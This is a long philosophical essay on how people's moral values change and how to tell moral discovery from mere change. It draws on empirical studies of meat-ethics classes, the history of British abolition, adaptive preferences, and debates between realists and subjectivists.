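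Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people also draw on the rules they already know, most of which concern acts. If nine in ten of those rules concern acts, the probability of the narrower, act-based rule after one example is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 95 per cent. To test this, they taught some participants three rules against allowing an outcome and others three rules against producing one. The first group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing the outcome.

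People who learn in this way will quickly pick up the morality around them, including its gaps. The size principle assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the wrongs the rule covers. Suppose a child in a slave-owning household hears adults condemn cruelty five times, each time over a free victim, although half the cruelty around her is done to slaves. Her examples favour a rule that protects only free people over one that protects everyone by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. She has reasoned correctly, but her sample is biased because the adults are indifferent to cruelty against slaves.

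Other habits of inference can make this worse. In *Rational rules*, Nichols also gives a statistical explanation of how people come to believe that whatever no rule forbids is permitted. Someone who believes this will assume that a new kind of harm is acceptable until somebody objects to it. People also treat agreement as evidence. In Ayars and Nichols's experiments in *Rational learners and metaethics*, participants used the degree of consensus about a moral claim to judge whether it was universally true. That is sensible if people have made up their minds independently, but the members of the slave-owning household have all learned from the same examples.

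The child can't foresee which rules she will learn, though her parents largely can. She needs examples from elsewhere to learn something they don't know or won't admit.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

A university class can provide such examples and arguments about them. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, tested whether a class on the ethics of eating meat changed what students bought for lunch. They studied 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups read an article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other groups read Peter Singer on giving to charity. Each group discussed its article for 50 minutes, and students could also watch a related film on their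 own.

About a week later, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 campus purchases by 495 students, and looked separately at purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude most snacks. They repeated the study in 2019 (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer 2023, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*). This time all 730 students in the courses studied meat ethics, half also saw a film with footage of factory farms, and the comparison group was students who were not taking the courses.

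| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, class on meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| 2017, class on charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| 2019, class on meat with film | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| 2019, class on meat without film | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| 2019, students not taking the courses | 52.0% | 53.0% |

In 2017 the class on meat reduced the share by about 6.6 percentage points relative to the class on charity. Many students seem to have cut down a little, but hardly anyone became a vegetarian. Of the 133 students with at least five such purchases after the class, only two were clearly vegetarian, and one of them had bought no meat before the class either. The effect did not fade over the following weeks, but the records were too limited to say much about how long it lasted.

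The 2019 results are less certain because the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class. Without the film, the fall was only just distinguishable from chance across all purchases, and not distinguishable among the larger ones. The film made no detectable difference to answers on the questionnaire. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent overall, and by about as much without the film as with it.

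It is harder to tell whether the students' values changed. In 2017, the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying meat was only −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in what students bought. Some students may have changed their minds about animals. Others may have started acting on a view they already held, or just lost their appetite for meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues mention argument, emotion and social influence as possible causes. Everyone who led a meat discussion in 2017 was a vegetarian, but most of the 2019 leaders were not, and their students cut down by about as much. Classmates may have mattered more than the leaders. At the end of the 2019 classes, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and the share who did so ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 79 per cent in another.

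Two further results from 2017 count against the simple idea that students hear a good argument and change their behaviour. Students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and only 10 per cent of those who used them chose a vegetarian meal, whichever class they had taken. Only a third of the students used their vouchers, so this test could easily have missed a small effect. Students who had read Singer's argument against spending on luxuries were less inclined to say they would avoid such spending than those who had read about meat.

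Researchers elsewhere have found similar effects on what students eat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study at Occidental College in which economics students heard about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of their purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. But Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, cite a follow-up by the same team in which a fall of 5.6 percentage points lasted three years.

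Hankins and colleagues ran two small studies. In one, 16 of the 22 people who watched a film about farming and the environment used a café voucher for a meal without meat, compared with 5 of the 17 who watched a film about renewable energy. In the other, with 102 students, about 20 per cent of those who saw a film on the environment or on ethics chose a vegan dinner, and nobody in the control group did. The ethics film had no clear effect by itself, and each participant chose only one meal, so these studies add little evidence about moral learning.

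*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a summary of a meta-analysis from the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, concludes that no approach or message is yet a well-validated way to reduce consumption of meat and animal products. Efforts to reduce only red and processed meat did better, with an average effect more than three times as large, according to Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy*. But someone who switches from beef to chicken for her heart has learned nothing about animals, and more animals may die as a result. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises the meta-analysis for leaving out small studies and for guesswork in coding the effects, so its discouraging conclusion may be premature.

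Before running the first Riverside study, Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat, while their collaborator Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, partly because he had found that ethics professors ate meat about as often as other professors. Most of the students had probably heard arguments for vegetarianism before and could have named animal suffering as the issue, but they would have found it harder to predict whether that concern would affect what they ordered.

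### How Britain turned against slavery

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s. He was deeply religious, but he had no scruples about the trade at the time. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on it with horror only once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses his case to ask how a whole society could fail to see such a wrong and then come to see it.

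Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that power biases moral judgment. People who benefit from controlling others have a motive to think it justified, hear mostly from people in the same position, and can easily mistake obedience for contentment. Argument alone rarely corrects these biases, because the people judging the arguments are the biased ones, and both sides of Britain's slavery debate could quote the Bible. Anderson holds that a society is more likely to correct such biases when everyone affected helps try out new ways of living and interpret the results.

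Enslaved people had no vote and very little access to the press, so they and their allies used other means. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an account of his life. His readers had seldom read a description of slavery by someone who had lived through it, and his book gave them the kind of example that the child in the slave-owning household never had. In 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions against the slave trade, so members could no longer suppose that only a few Quakers objected. Over Christmas in 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica, led by the Baptist preacher Samuel Sharpe, refused to work without wages. The strike became a revolt, for which the authorities executed more than 300 people, and afterwards it was hard to claim that enslaved people were content.

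Anderson sees such protest as a way to make moral claims as well as to apply pressure. The revolt did both, and the pressure came from making slavery more dangerous and expensive to keep. Its influence on Parliament therefore doesn't show how much members learned from it. Some may have voted for abolition out of fear, without changing their view of the people who had rebelled.

Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the British Empire. Full freedom came in 1838, after a period of forced "apprenticeship". Anderson treats emancipation as an experiment in living, a way of trying out a moral principle by living according to it. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would turn violent and refuse to work, while many abolitionists had predicted that free workers would produce more than slaves.

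The violence did not come, and freed people did work, but many in Jamaica left the estates to farm land of their own, and sugar production fell steeply. This looked like failure to anyone who thought freedom meant working on a plantation for wages, but anyone who thought it included choosing one's own work could see that the families who left were using their freedom. Anderson argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of their labour were critical in shaping what people took freedom to mean. Her method gives freed people a say in judging the experiment, which they would otherwise have lacked. But the planters were affected too, and letting everyone affected interpret the results doesn't guarantee agreement.

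The main rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery when the West Indian colonies were in decline and industrial capitalists no longer needed them. If economic interest explains the whole change, Parliament would have ended slavery even if slavery had been harmless, so the change was not a response to the wrong. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Britain banned it. Parliament also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. That payment is hard to explain as a way to save money, though it shows how much influence the owners still had.

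Economic interest could have contributed in another way. Growing industrial towns such as Manchester contained many people who had the means to campaign and could take Equiano seriously because they had no slaves to lose. On this view, people learned from the testimony and protest, and economic change helps to explain who was free to do so. Kwame Anthony Appiah offers another explanation, which *The New York Review of Books* discusses. He thinks a change in people's ideas of honour explains why abolition came as quickly as it did. These causes could all have operated together, and a single country's history gives little basis for measuring how much each contributed.

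Few people could have predicted how opposition to slavery would develop. It grew into a widespread movement over 150 years, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the campaign of the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath, which the earliest objectors could not have foreseen. The committee that formed in London in 1787 attacked only the slave trade, and most of its members would have been surprised to learn that Parliament would vote to free the slaves within fifty years. Even those who hoped for this usually imagined freed people working on the same estates for wages. Few abolitionists had asked enslaved people what they would do with their freedom, though many in Jamaica had a better idea because they already grew food on small plots and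 sold it at Sunday markets.

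## Telling moral discovery from mere change

People who turned against slavery believed that they had learned something. A recruit who comes to put obedience to his leader above everything else believes the same. Each uses the values the change produced to approve of it, so approval can't distinguish the two cases. Yet people regularly rely on their future approval when they make decisions, and they are often right to.

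### Being glad afterwards

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a choice between working on a paper and going to a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, so she concludes that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old could use the same argument to conclude that she should have a baby now, since she would love the child and be glad he existed. The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, could use it to turn down a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear. If Stevie grows up deaf, his deafness will shape his interests, friendships and character, and his parents will love the man he has become and won't wish he had turned out utterly different.

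Harman thinks the girl and the parents both reason badly. Her view of the parents is controversial because she holds that deafness limits a life in ways that deaf culture does not make up for, which many deaf people dispute. Her objection to the parents' argument doesn't depend on who is right. The parents would be glad of the son they had whether or not deafness had made his life worse, so their gladness can't show whether it did.

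Harman argues that a woman who became a mother at fourteen can accept that things would have gone much better if she had waited and had a different child, and still reasonably prefer that her own child exists. In Harman's view, love has not clouded this later judgement. Which preferences are reasonable for her depends partly on whom she loves, and before she conceives there is no such child for her to love.

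Harman uses these cases against a version of the reflection principle for desire. This version covers any reasonable preference that a person reasonably expects to have later, as long as she will then be in no worse a position to judge. The girl meets every condition, but she still shouldn't want a baby now. Schwarz's version survives because it covers only changes that new information produces, and a mother's preferences change after a birth partly because she loves her child.

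The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love the child she had in her twenties. She can't decide by asking which choice would make her more glad. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet if she had the child, she would be far more glad of it than she would be of having sensibly stopped at four.

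Harman concludes that later gladness is usually evidence for a choice, but that other facts can cancel this evidence. Suppose a woman deciding whether to work is 90 per cent likely to be glad she worked if working is the better choice, and 20 per cent likely if it is not. If she starts out 50 per cent confident that she should work, learning that she will be glad should raise her confidence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. The girl is almost certain to be glad of her baby whether or not having it is the better choice, so learning that she will be glad should not change her confidence that she should have it.

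According to Harman, expecting to be glad about a choice is not good evidence for making it if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone. The evidence also fails if the person would be glad only because she could no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been. For example, someone considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime may expect to become tougher and more respectful of authority, and to be pleased about it, though she now likes her habit of challenging authority. Harman denies that this gives her a reason to join. Many changes in ultimate values resemble this one, so gladness is weak evidence in the cases where people would most like to use it.

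### Approval that the change itself produces

In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that he can't reach and says they are too green to eat. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (2016, first published 1983) calls such a preference adaptive, meaning that someone has adjusted it to what he can get. The fox's indifference hardly justifies keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he can't have them.

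A person's opinion of her own desires can have the same kind of origin. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she were a wife who wanted to. If her opinion of her desires decides which ones she should keep, she should get rid of her reluctance, even though that opinion also came from her upbringing.

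In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine with the same effect as the surgery that makes a patient want everything that actually happens. A person may object that she doesn't want anyone to interfere with her desires, but the operator can change that desire first. Everyone comes out content, so their contentment is no evidence that the machine did them any good.

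Zinke also describes a change of desires that seems right. A teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, so her parents try to interest her in painting or sport. She may come to love painting because she couldn't be a pop star. Fitting one's desires to one's circumstances is therefore not always a fault. To distinguish her case from the fox's, we have to look at how each of them changed.

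### Whether the change responded to reasons

One test is whether the person would have changed even without a good reason. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, writes about people in the later stages of dementia who stop caring about things that used to matter to them. A woman who tended a garden for forty years might now walk past it without interest. She would have lost interest however good the garden was, so she hasn't discovered that gardens are worthless. Her carers still face Franklin-Hall's question of whether to be guided by her former values or her present ones. Anna, who gave up meat, is different if she would have kept eating it had she concluded that animals feel nothing.

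This test gives the wrong answer when the evidence is misleading. The child in the slave-owning household responded to evidence at every step and still arrived at a rule that protected only free people.

It is also hard to apply to changes that come through feeling, because a person may not know what she is responding to. The woman who visits the hospice may not be able to tell whether she is growing fond of the patients or of being thanked.

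### Whether the earlier self would have accepted the process

A person might accept a process of change without accepting its result, as a defendant can accept that a trial was fair and still hate the verdict. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) describes an account of autonomy that John Christman built on this idea. On this account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Christman adds conditions to exclude people who fail to resist because something has impaired their reflection.

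Ammann calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, leaving aside whether the new value is a good one. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in the process. Ammann proposes that legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the change herself and could slow, halt or redirect it along the way. The account allows for intermediate cases, such as Finley, whose passion for jazz grew out of videos that a recommendation system kept showing them. (In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes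 in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.)

Asking whether the earlier self would have accepted the process gives the right answer for both Daniel, who would have accepted weeks of listening, and Elsa, who would have refused the drugs. But it seems to give the wrong answer for a pianist whose childhood teacher bullied her into practising. She hated his methods and would have stopped the lessons if she could, yet she now loves the piano and understands it subtly. The teacher did wrong, but it would be odd to conclude that the pianist had discovered nothing.

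The earlier self may also refuse a good process for bad reasons. A planter who thought it beneath him to listen to enslaved people would have resisted any process that made him listen. The recruit, by contrast, accepted every step of his change, from his first visit to the evening he let the older members judge his progress.

Ammann's condition helps with the recruit, because we can ask at each stage whether he could have left. In the first year he could have, and he might have wanted to. By the third year he may still be free to leave, but the community has caused him to lose the wish to. Being able to change course is worth most to someone who still has a point of view from which they might want to. A friend outside the community could give the recruit such a point of view, if he kept seeing her.

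Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy would sometimes rule out good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button. A legitimate change can also be for the worse. Daniel might have spent the same weeks, just as freely, learning to admire a singer whose lyrics are cruel.

### Explaining the old view's mistake

To tell moral discovery from mere change, we might ask whether a person can explain, from her new view, how she came to hold the old one, and whether she could have explained the new view away while she still held the old one. For example, someone who knows that the Earth turns can explain why the sun seems to cross the sky, but someone who thinks the sun goes round the Earth has no comparable explanation of how astronomers came to be wrong.

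If the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example, M, has a sound new opinion of her daughter-in-law, D, she can explain why her old one was wrong. She thought D childish because she was jealous, and she can point to other times when jealousy made her unfair. Before she changed her mind, she might have said that such a change would only mean she was going soft, but she would have needed evidence for that too, such as a new habit of overlooking everyone's faults. Slavery's opponents could similarly explain why planters defended it, since planters profited from slavery and heard mostly from other planters. Such an explanation has to rest on something besides the new view, because otherwise each side can accuse the other of blindness indefinitely.

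A sufficiently ambitious theory can pass this test without being true. Imagine a young man who has always been kind in a simple way and has never thought much about why. He reads a book arguing that pity is a trick by which the weak hold back the strong. He can now explain his old kindness by saying that the trick had fooled him. His old view can't explain the new one, because his kindness came with no theory of why anyone would abandon it. The new view passes the test because it is more ambitious than the old one and has an explanation for everything.

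Sometimes there is also no mistake to explain. When Bob came to value compassion as well as courage, he did not have to think he had been wrong about courage. Callard had no earlier opinion of the scribes for her gratitude to correct. The test suits cases like Anna's, where a new value replaces an old one, but it helps little when someone comes to care about more things.

### Knowing the cause and arriving by another route

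The fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised he thought so only because they were out of reach. Colburn builds his account of adaptive preferences on this point. He calls an influence covert if it explains a person's commitment only as long as she doesn't know about it. One of his examples, borrowed from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single frames of an ice-cream advertisement during a film. People come out wanting ice cream and believe they want it because it is delicious. Once they learn about the frames, they may give up the desire, feel it as an unwanted craving, or find reasons of their own for wanting ice cream. In each case, the frames no longer fully explain a desire they sincerely hold.

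Colburn contrasts this with character planning, in which a person knows that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to suit them. The girl who couldn't sing may know that she took up painting because her first ambition was hopeless. If she still loves painting when she thinks about this, her love of it is less suspect than the fox's contempt for the grapes.

Knowing what caused a change in values is more reassuring if other people have reached the same value by different routes. Suppose each route leads people to a value 80 per cent of the time if the value is worth having and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that the value is worth having should be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73 per cent, confident after one route has led to it, and 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.3³), or about 95 per cent, confident after three independent routes have. But if three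 friends all took their view from the same teacher, they count as one route, and she should stay at 73 per cent.

Routes to a value can look independent when they share a bias. People in many places that had little contact with one another have believed that a family must answer an insult with a killing. A young man who comes to feel this duty may know that his grandfather taught it to him, and that a reputation for revenge kept the family safe in a valley without police. He can know all this and still feel the duty as strongly as before. Many societies have reached the same value separately, but they may have had fear and the lack of a court in common.

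Some good changes would fail the same test. A man might grow gentler with his children after an illness, learn that the illness altered his temper, and begin to doubt that his gentleness means anything. He could be wrong, because learning that a value has a discreditable or irrelevant cause removes one reason to trust it, but there may be others he hasn't considered.

### Judging the past by the present

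All four tests assume that some changes really are improvements. Karnofsky's *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* reports a common objection to that assumption. According to the objection, people today are glad that homosexuality is more widely accepted and call this progress because they are judging the past by present standards, which naturally favor the present. Future generations will judge today's people just as harshly, and on this view they will be no more right, because the changes are random.

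The objection is stronger than it may look, because random change would look like progress to everyone who lived through it. If a society's values were a point on a line, and each generation moved the point one step left or right by tossing a coin, the squared distance between the start and the end would average k after k generations. A historian in generation 100 who measured the past against her own values would find, on average, a squared distance of 100 at the beginning, 50 halfway through and 0 in her own time, so history would seem to have been moving toward her values. A historian in generation 200 would see the same pattern leading to her own values, and generation 100 would look morally backward to her.

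Karnofsky replies that by progress he means changes his reader would count as improvements, not just any changes that happen to come. They might be improvements because they get closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what a future version of himself who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices. He expects most readers to agree that the acceptance of homosexuality is more than a random change, and he says he has a deep disagreement with those who don't.

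The reply shows that someone can believe in moral progress without believing that later values are always better. It doesn't remove the circularity, though, because Karnofsky leaves readers to use their present judgement to decide which changes count as progress.

Examining how a change came about should help distinguish discovery from mere change, since one can do this without first deciding whether the result was good. A critic may answer that people trust certain processes only because those processes led to values they now hold. For example, someone who admires how Equiano's testimony changed minds probably already opposes slavery.

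One answer is that people often accepted the standards before the change and independently of it. English lawyers had long held that no one should be a judge in his own cause, and a planter would have insisted on that rule in a quarrel over land. A second answer is that we can check a process on questions of fact, where the truth sometimes comes out later. If witnesses who stand to gain from a lie turn out to be less reliable about who moved a fence, that is some reason to distrust interested witnesses on other subjects. Neither answer relies on the view that slavery is wrong.

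The process tests also do more than repeat people's preferences about outcomes, because the two sometimes conflict. Elsa's love of jazz is harmless, but she acquired it in an objectionable way. The pianist's love of music came from lessons that she would have stopped.

Still, applying a standard takes moral judgement. A planter could agree that both sides of a dispute should speak, yet deny that slaves were a side. The religious community may agree that clear thinking is important, yet regard doubt as a kind of confusion. People in such cases are now arguing about whose testimony counts or what clear thinking involves, rather than about what is valuable. That is some progress, because they may find more to agree on in these new questions, though they may not.

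### Asking the same question again

Before calling someone's new answer a change of view, it helps to know how much her answers vary when nothing has happened. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would give them, and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions.

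On average, participants gave their less frequent answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so about 35 per cent of the time, rather than 50, because one answer would usually come up more often by chance. The participants were much more consistent than that, even in the hardest cases, and were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient.

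To look for shifts in view, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each of the eight facts. They then measured how far the models from two sessions agreed about new pairs of patients, beyond what chance would produce:

(p_obs − p_exp)/(1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. The researchers then split people at the median by how steady their answers were and by how steady their models were.

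| | Steady models | Shifting models |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people, who relied more and more on the fact they found most important | 49 people, who did the same but began by using more of the facts |
| Wavering answers | 55 people, who went on using many of the facts in much the same way | 153 people, who used many of the facts and kept changing how much each one counted |

The division doesn't establish that the right-hand column shows changes of view or that the 55 people at the lower left are noise. People who came to rely on one fact may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been tired. The 153 whose models kept shifting may have been rethinking the problem, though they answered faster than the 55, which suggests less thought. A model fitted to 60 inconsistent answers will also shift between sessions by chance alone. Keswani and colleagues say that choices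 by themselves can't reveal why a person changed.

They also argue that the wavering was not just random, because people wavered more over comparisons they found difficult. I think this is weak evidence, because random lapses of attention would produce the same pattern. When someone sees the two patients as nearly equal, a small lapse is enough to change her answer.

The instability made people harder to predict. A small neural network trained on each person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were unsteady in both respects than for the 147 who were steady in both. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. In three of the four sessions tested, predictions for the unsteady group also got worse the longer ago the training session was. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person gives one answer 80 per cent of the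 time and the other 20 per cent, even the best possible prediction will be wrong one time in five.

The study lasted only days and asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so it provides little evidence about changes that take years. Its results do suggest that a single reversed judgement is a poor sign that someone has learned something.

Asking people how confident they are in a moral claim would help separate learning from noise. Someone with confidence p has an uncertainty of p(1 − p). If she changes her confidence only by learning, each change reduces that uncertainty, on average, by the square of the change. The squares of all her changes should therefore add up, on average, to no more than her initial uncertainty. Someone whose confidence goes from 50 per cent to 90, then to 20, then to 80 has a total of 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.36 = 1.01, about four times her limit of 0.25. Misleading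 evidence could produce such a total in one person, but if a whole group averaged close to it, most of their movement would have to come from something other than learning.

### Safeguards for a change still to come

Someone deciding whether to let her values change can't yet apply the tests to the result, but she can choose the conditions for the change. The failures already described suggest which conditions to ask for.

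She should be able to hear criticism throughout, including from people who don't share the value she is moving towards. Such criticism is the best protection against a biased set of examples, and it would have helped the child in the slave-owning household and the young man with the book about pity.

Nobody with an interest in how a person's values change should control what she hears or whether she can stop. The condition limits only control, because a rule excluding everyone with an interest would have silenced Equiano. Enslaved people had a greater interest than anyone in changing British minds, and they were also the people most worth hearing. But they could not keep their readers from hearing the planters' side.

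She should keep the option of reversing the change if possible. If the change can't be reversed, the other safeguards have to be stronger. Because the change may remove her wish to reverse it, she could set a date to review it with someone who will not go through it.

These conditions make a good result more likely without ensuring it. Suppose half the changes a person might undergo would be improvements, and the safeguards let through 90 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the others. Then 0.15/(0.45 + 0.15), or a quarter, of the changes that get through will not be improvements. No one can measure these figures for real changes of value, but some bad changes will almost certainly get through. Critics can point out only what some of them have noticed, and a whole society may share a blind spot.

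A person whose values changed under these safeguards may therefore act on her new value without first proving it correct, and anyone who doubts it should have a specific reason. Suppose the woman with the hill farm rents it for a year, has friends to stay every month, and takes no advice from the landlord about whether to renew. If she comes to care about the old breed of sheep, her friends would need a stronger objection than that she never used to. They might point out, for instance, that she stopped answering their letters in November and began talking about the sheep in December.

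## Whether new values are discovered or made

Suppose the woman on the hill farm went on answering her letters, and her friends can find no fault with the way she came to care about the old breed of sheep. They may still disagree about what happened to her. One friend thinks the sheep were worth caring about all along and she finally noticed. Another thinks she learned something about herself, which is what she would care about once she knew enough. A third thinks there was no answer to whether the sheep mattered until she committed herself to saving the flock, and that her commitment helped make them matter. They disagree about what she could have been right or wrong about, and this affects what she could have endorsed before she left the city.

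### Facts that were there all along

The first friend is a realist. She thinks an unforeseen change in values can be a discovery, as when a chemist finds a substance she was not looking for. The woman could have a good reason to look without knowing about the sheep. But she needed some assurance that her later judgement would track what matters, and realists find it hard to provide that.

Sharon Street posed the problem in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has shaped the attitudes people start from. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, so people now tend to believe that parents should care for their children. Darwin wrote in 1871 that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street asks how selection is related to the facts about value.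 If there is no relation, people's values match the facts only by luck. If realists say that selection favoured ancestors who could see the facts, they are making a scientific claim, and there is a simpler explanation. People who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not such care is good, so the claim that it is good adds nothing to the explanation.

David Enoch, a realist, answered in 2010 by supposing that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people to value whatever helped them and their relatives survive. If survival is good, selection pushed them roughly towards the truth, without their ancestors having to detect it. But a thoughtful hive bee could argue the same way from the premise that killing brothers is good. A realist can reply that people can't check their eyesight either without trusting some of what they see. This reply allows someone who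 already trusts her basic values to keep trusting them, but it doesn't give a doubter a reason to trust hers.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offered another reply in 2012. They argued that natural selection can't easily explain why some people care impartially about everyone, since concern for distant strangers did little for anyone's descendants. If so, some values that people reach late and by argument may be better justified than the ones they grew up with. But Street points out that people reason about values from other values, so a distortion in the starting points can carry through to the conclusions. For example, the woman who gave up bacon after thinking about a caged dog relied on her concern for dogs.

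Doubt of this kind can be partial. In the earlier example, a woman was choosing whether to give her savings to wild rivers or a hospice, and by her own estimates an honest study of the rivers was worth 2 to her. Suppose she now thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that her conclusions will depend on how much rivers matter. Otherwise, whatever the truth, she will end up valuing them at 10 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4. If she ends up at 10, she should be only 80 per cent confident (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) that they are worth 10, so their expected value is 8. If she ends up at 0, she should choose the hospice, worth 5. The expected value of studying first is now 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, compared with 6 for choosing the rivers straight away, so the study adds 0.8 instead of 2. If her conclusions have no connection with the facts and she follows them anyway, the expected value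 of studying falls to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6, which is worse than not studying.

A realist can therefore endorse an unforeseen change to the extent that she trusts the process to track the facts.

### Being right about yourself

Someone who rejects independent facts about value might say that whatever she now approves of is right for her. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics*, a 2006 blog post, objects that this would make everyone infallible, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless. People also seem able to improve their desires by learning. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged, then losing the desire on learning that he is the defence lawyer, not the accused.

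The second friend's view, idealising subjectivism, allows for such mistakes. On this view, what matters to a person is what she would care about if she were informed and had reflected well. Peter Railton proposed an influential version in *Facts and Values* (1986). On his account, a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of her, thinking clearly, would want her to want in her actual situation. The double "want" is there because the informed version has different needs from the actual person. The informed version of a lost traveller doesn't need a map, but she would want the traveller to want one.

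David Lewis gave a related account in 1989. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and held that a thing is a value if people would value it once they had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis requires the idealised person to have completely accurate powers of imagination, but not to know every truth.

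On both accounts, the informed person's attitudes make the thing good for her, whereas a realist would say that she detects its goodness through them. This avoids Street's dilemma, because evolution only helps to explain where a person starts. It also means that a person can discover a value she did not foresee. In Sobel's example, someone has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. Similarly, when the woman was in the city, it may already have been true that she would care about the sheep if she knew them well. The drawback is that someone whose informed self would delight in cruelty makes no mistake in delighting in it.

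### Whether anyone could know every life

The informed self has to know what each possible life would be like. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that one person could know this. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates the argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Someone choosing between ice creams keeps the same tastes whichever she eats, but someone choosing between these lives is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. Fully appreciating either life normally requires already being a certain sort of person. An informed self who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character on which to base a preference.

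Sobel raised a similar problem in 1994. If the adviser lives through every possible life in turn, then after many kisses she can no longer experience a first kiss the way someone who has never kissed anybody does. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she may remember judging the same life differently from inside different lives, with no obvious way to decide which judgement counts.

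*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of this debate on LessWrong, replies that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake, a standard no method of moral judgement could meet. It describes Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Norlin suggests lowering the requirement from knowing everything to knowing all that the person is capable of knowing. Murphy (1999) also thinks a more modest requirement might avoid the objection.

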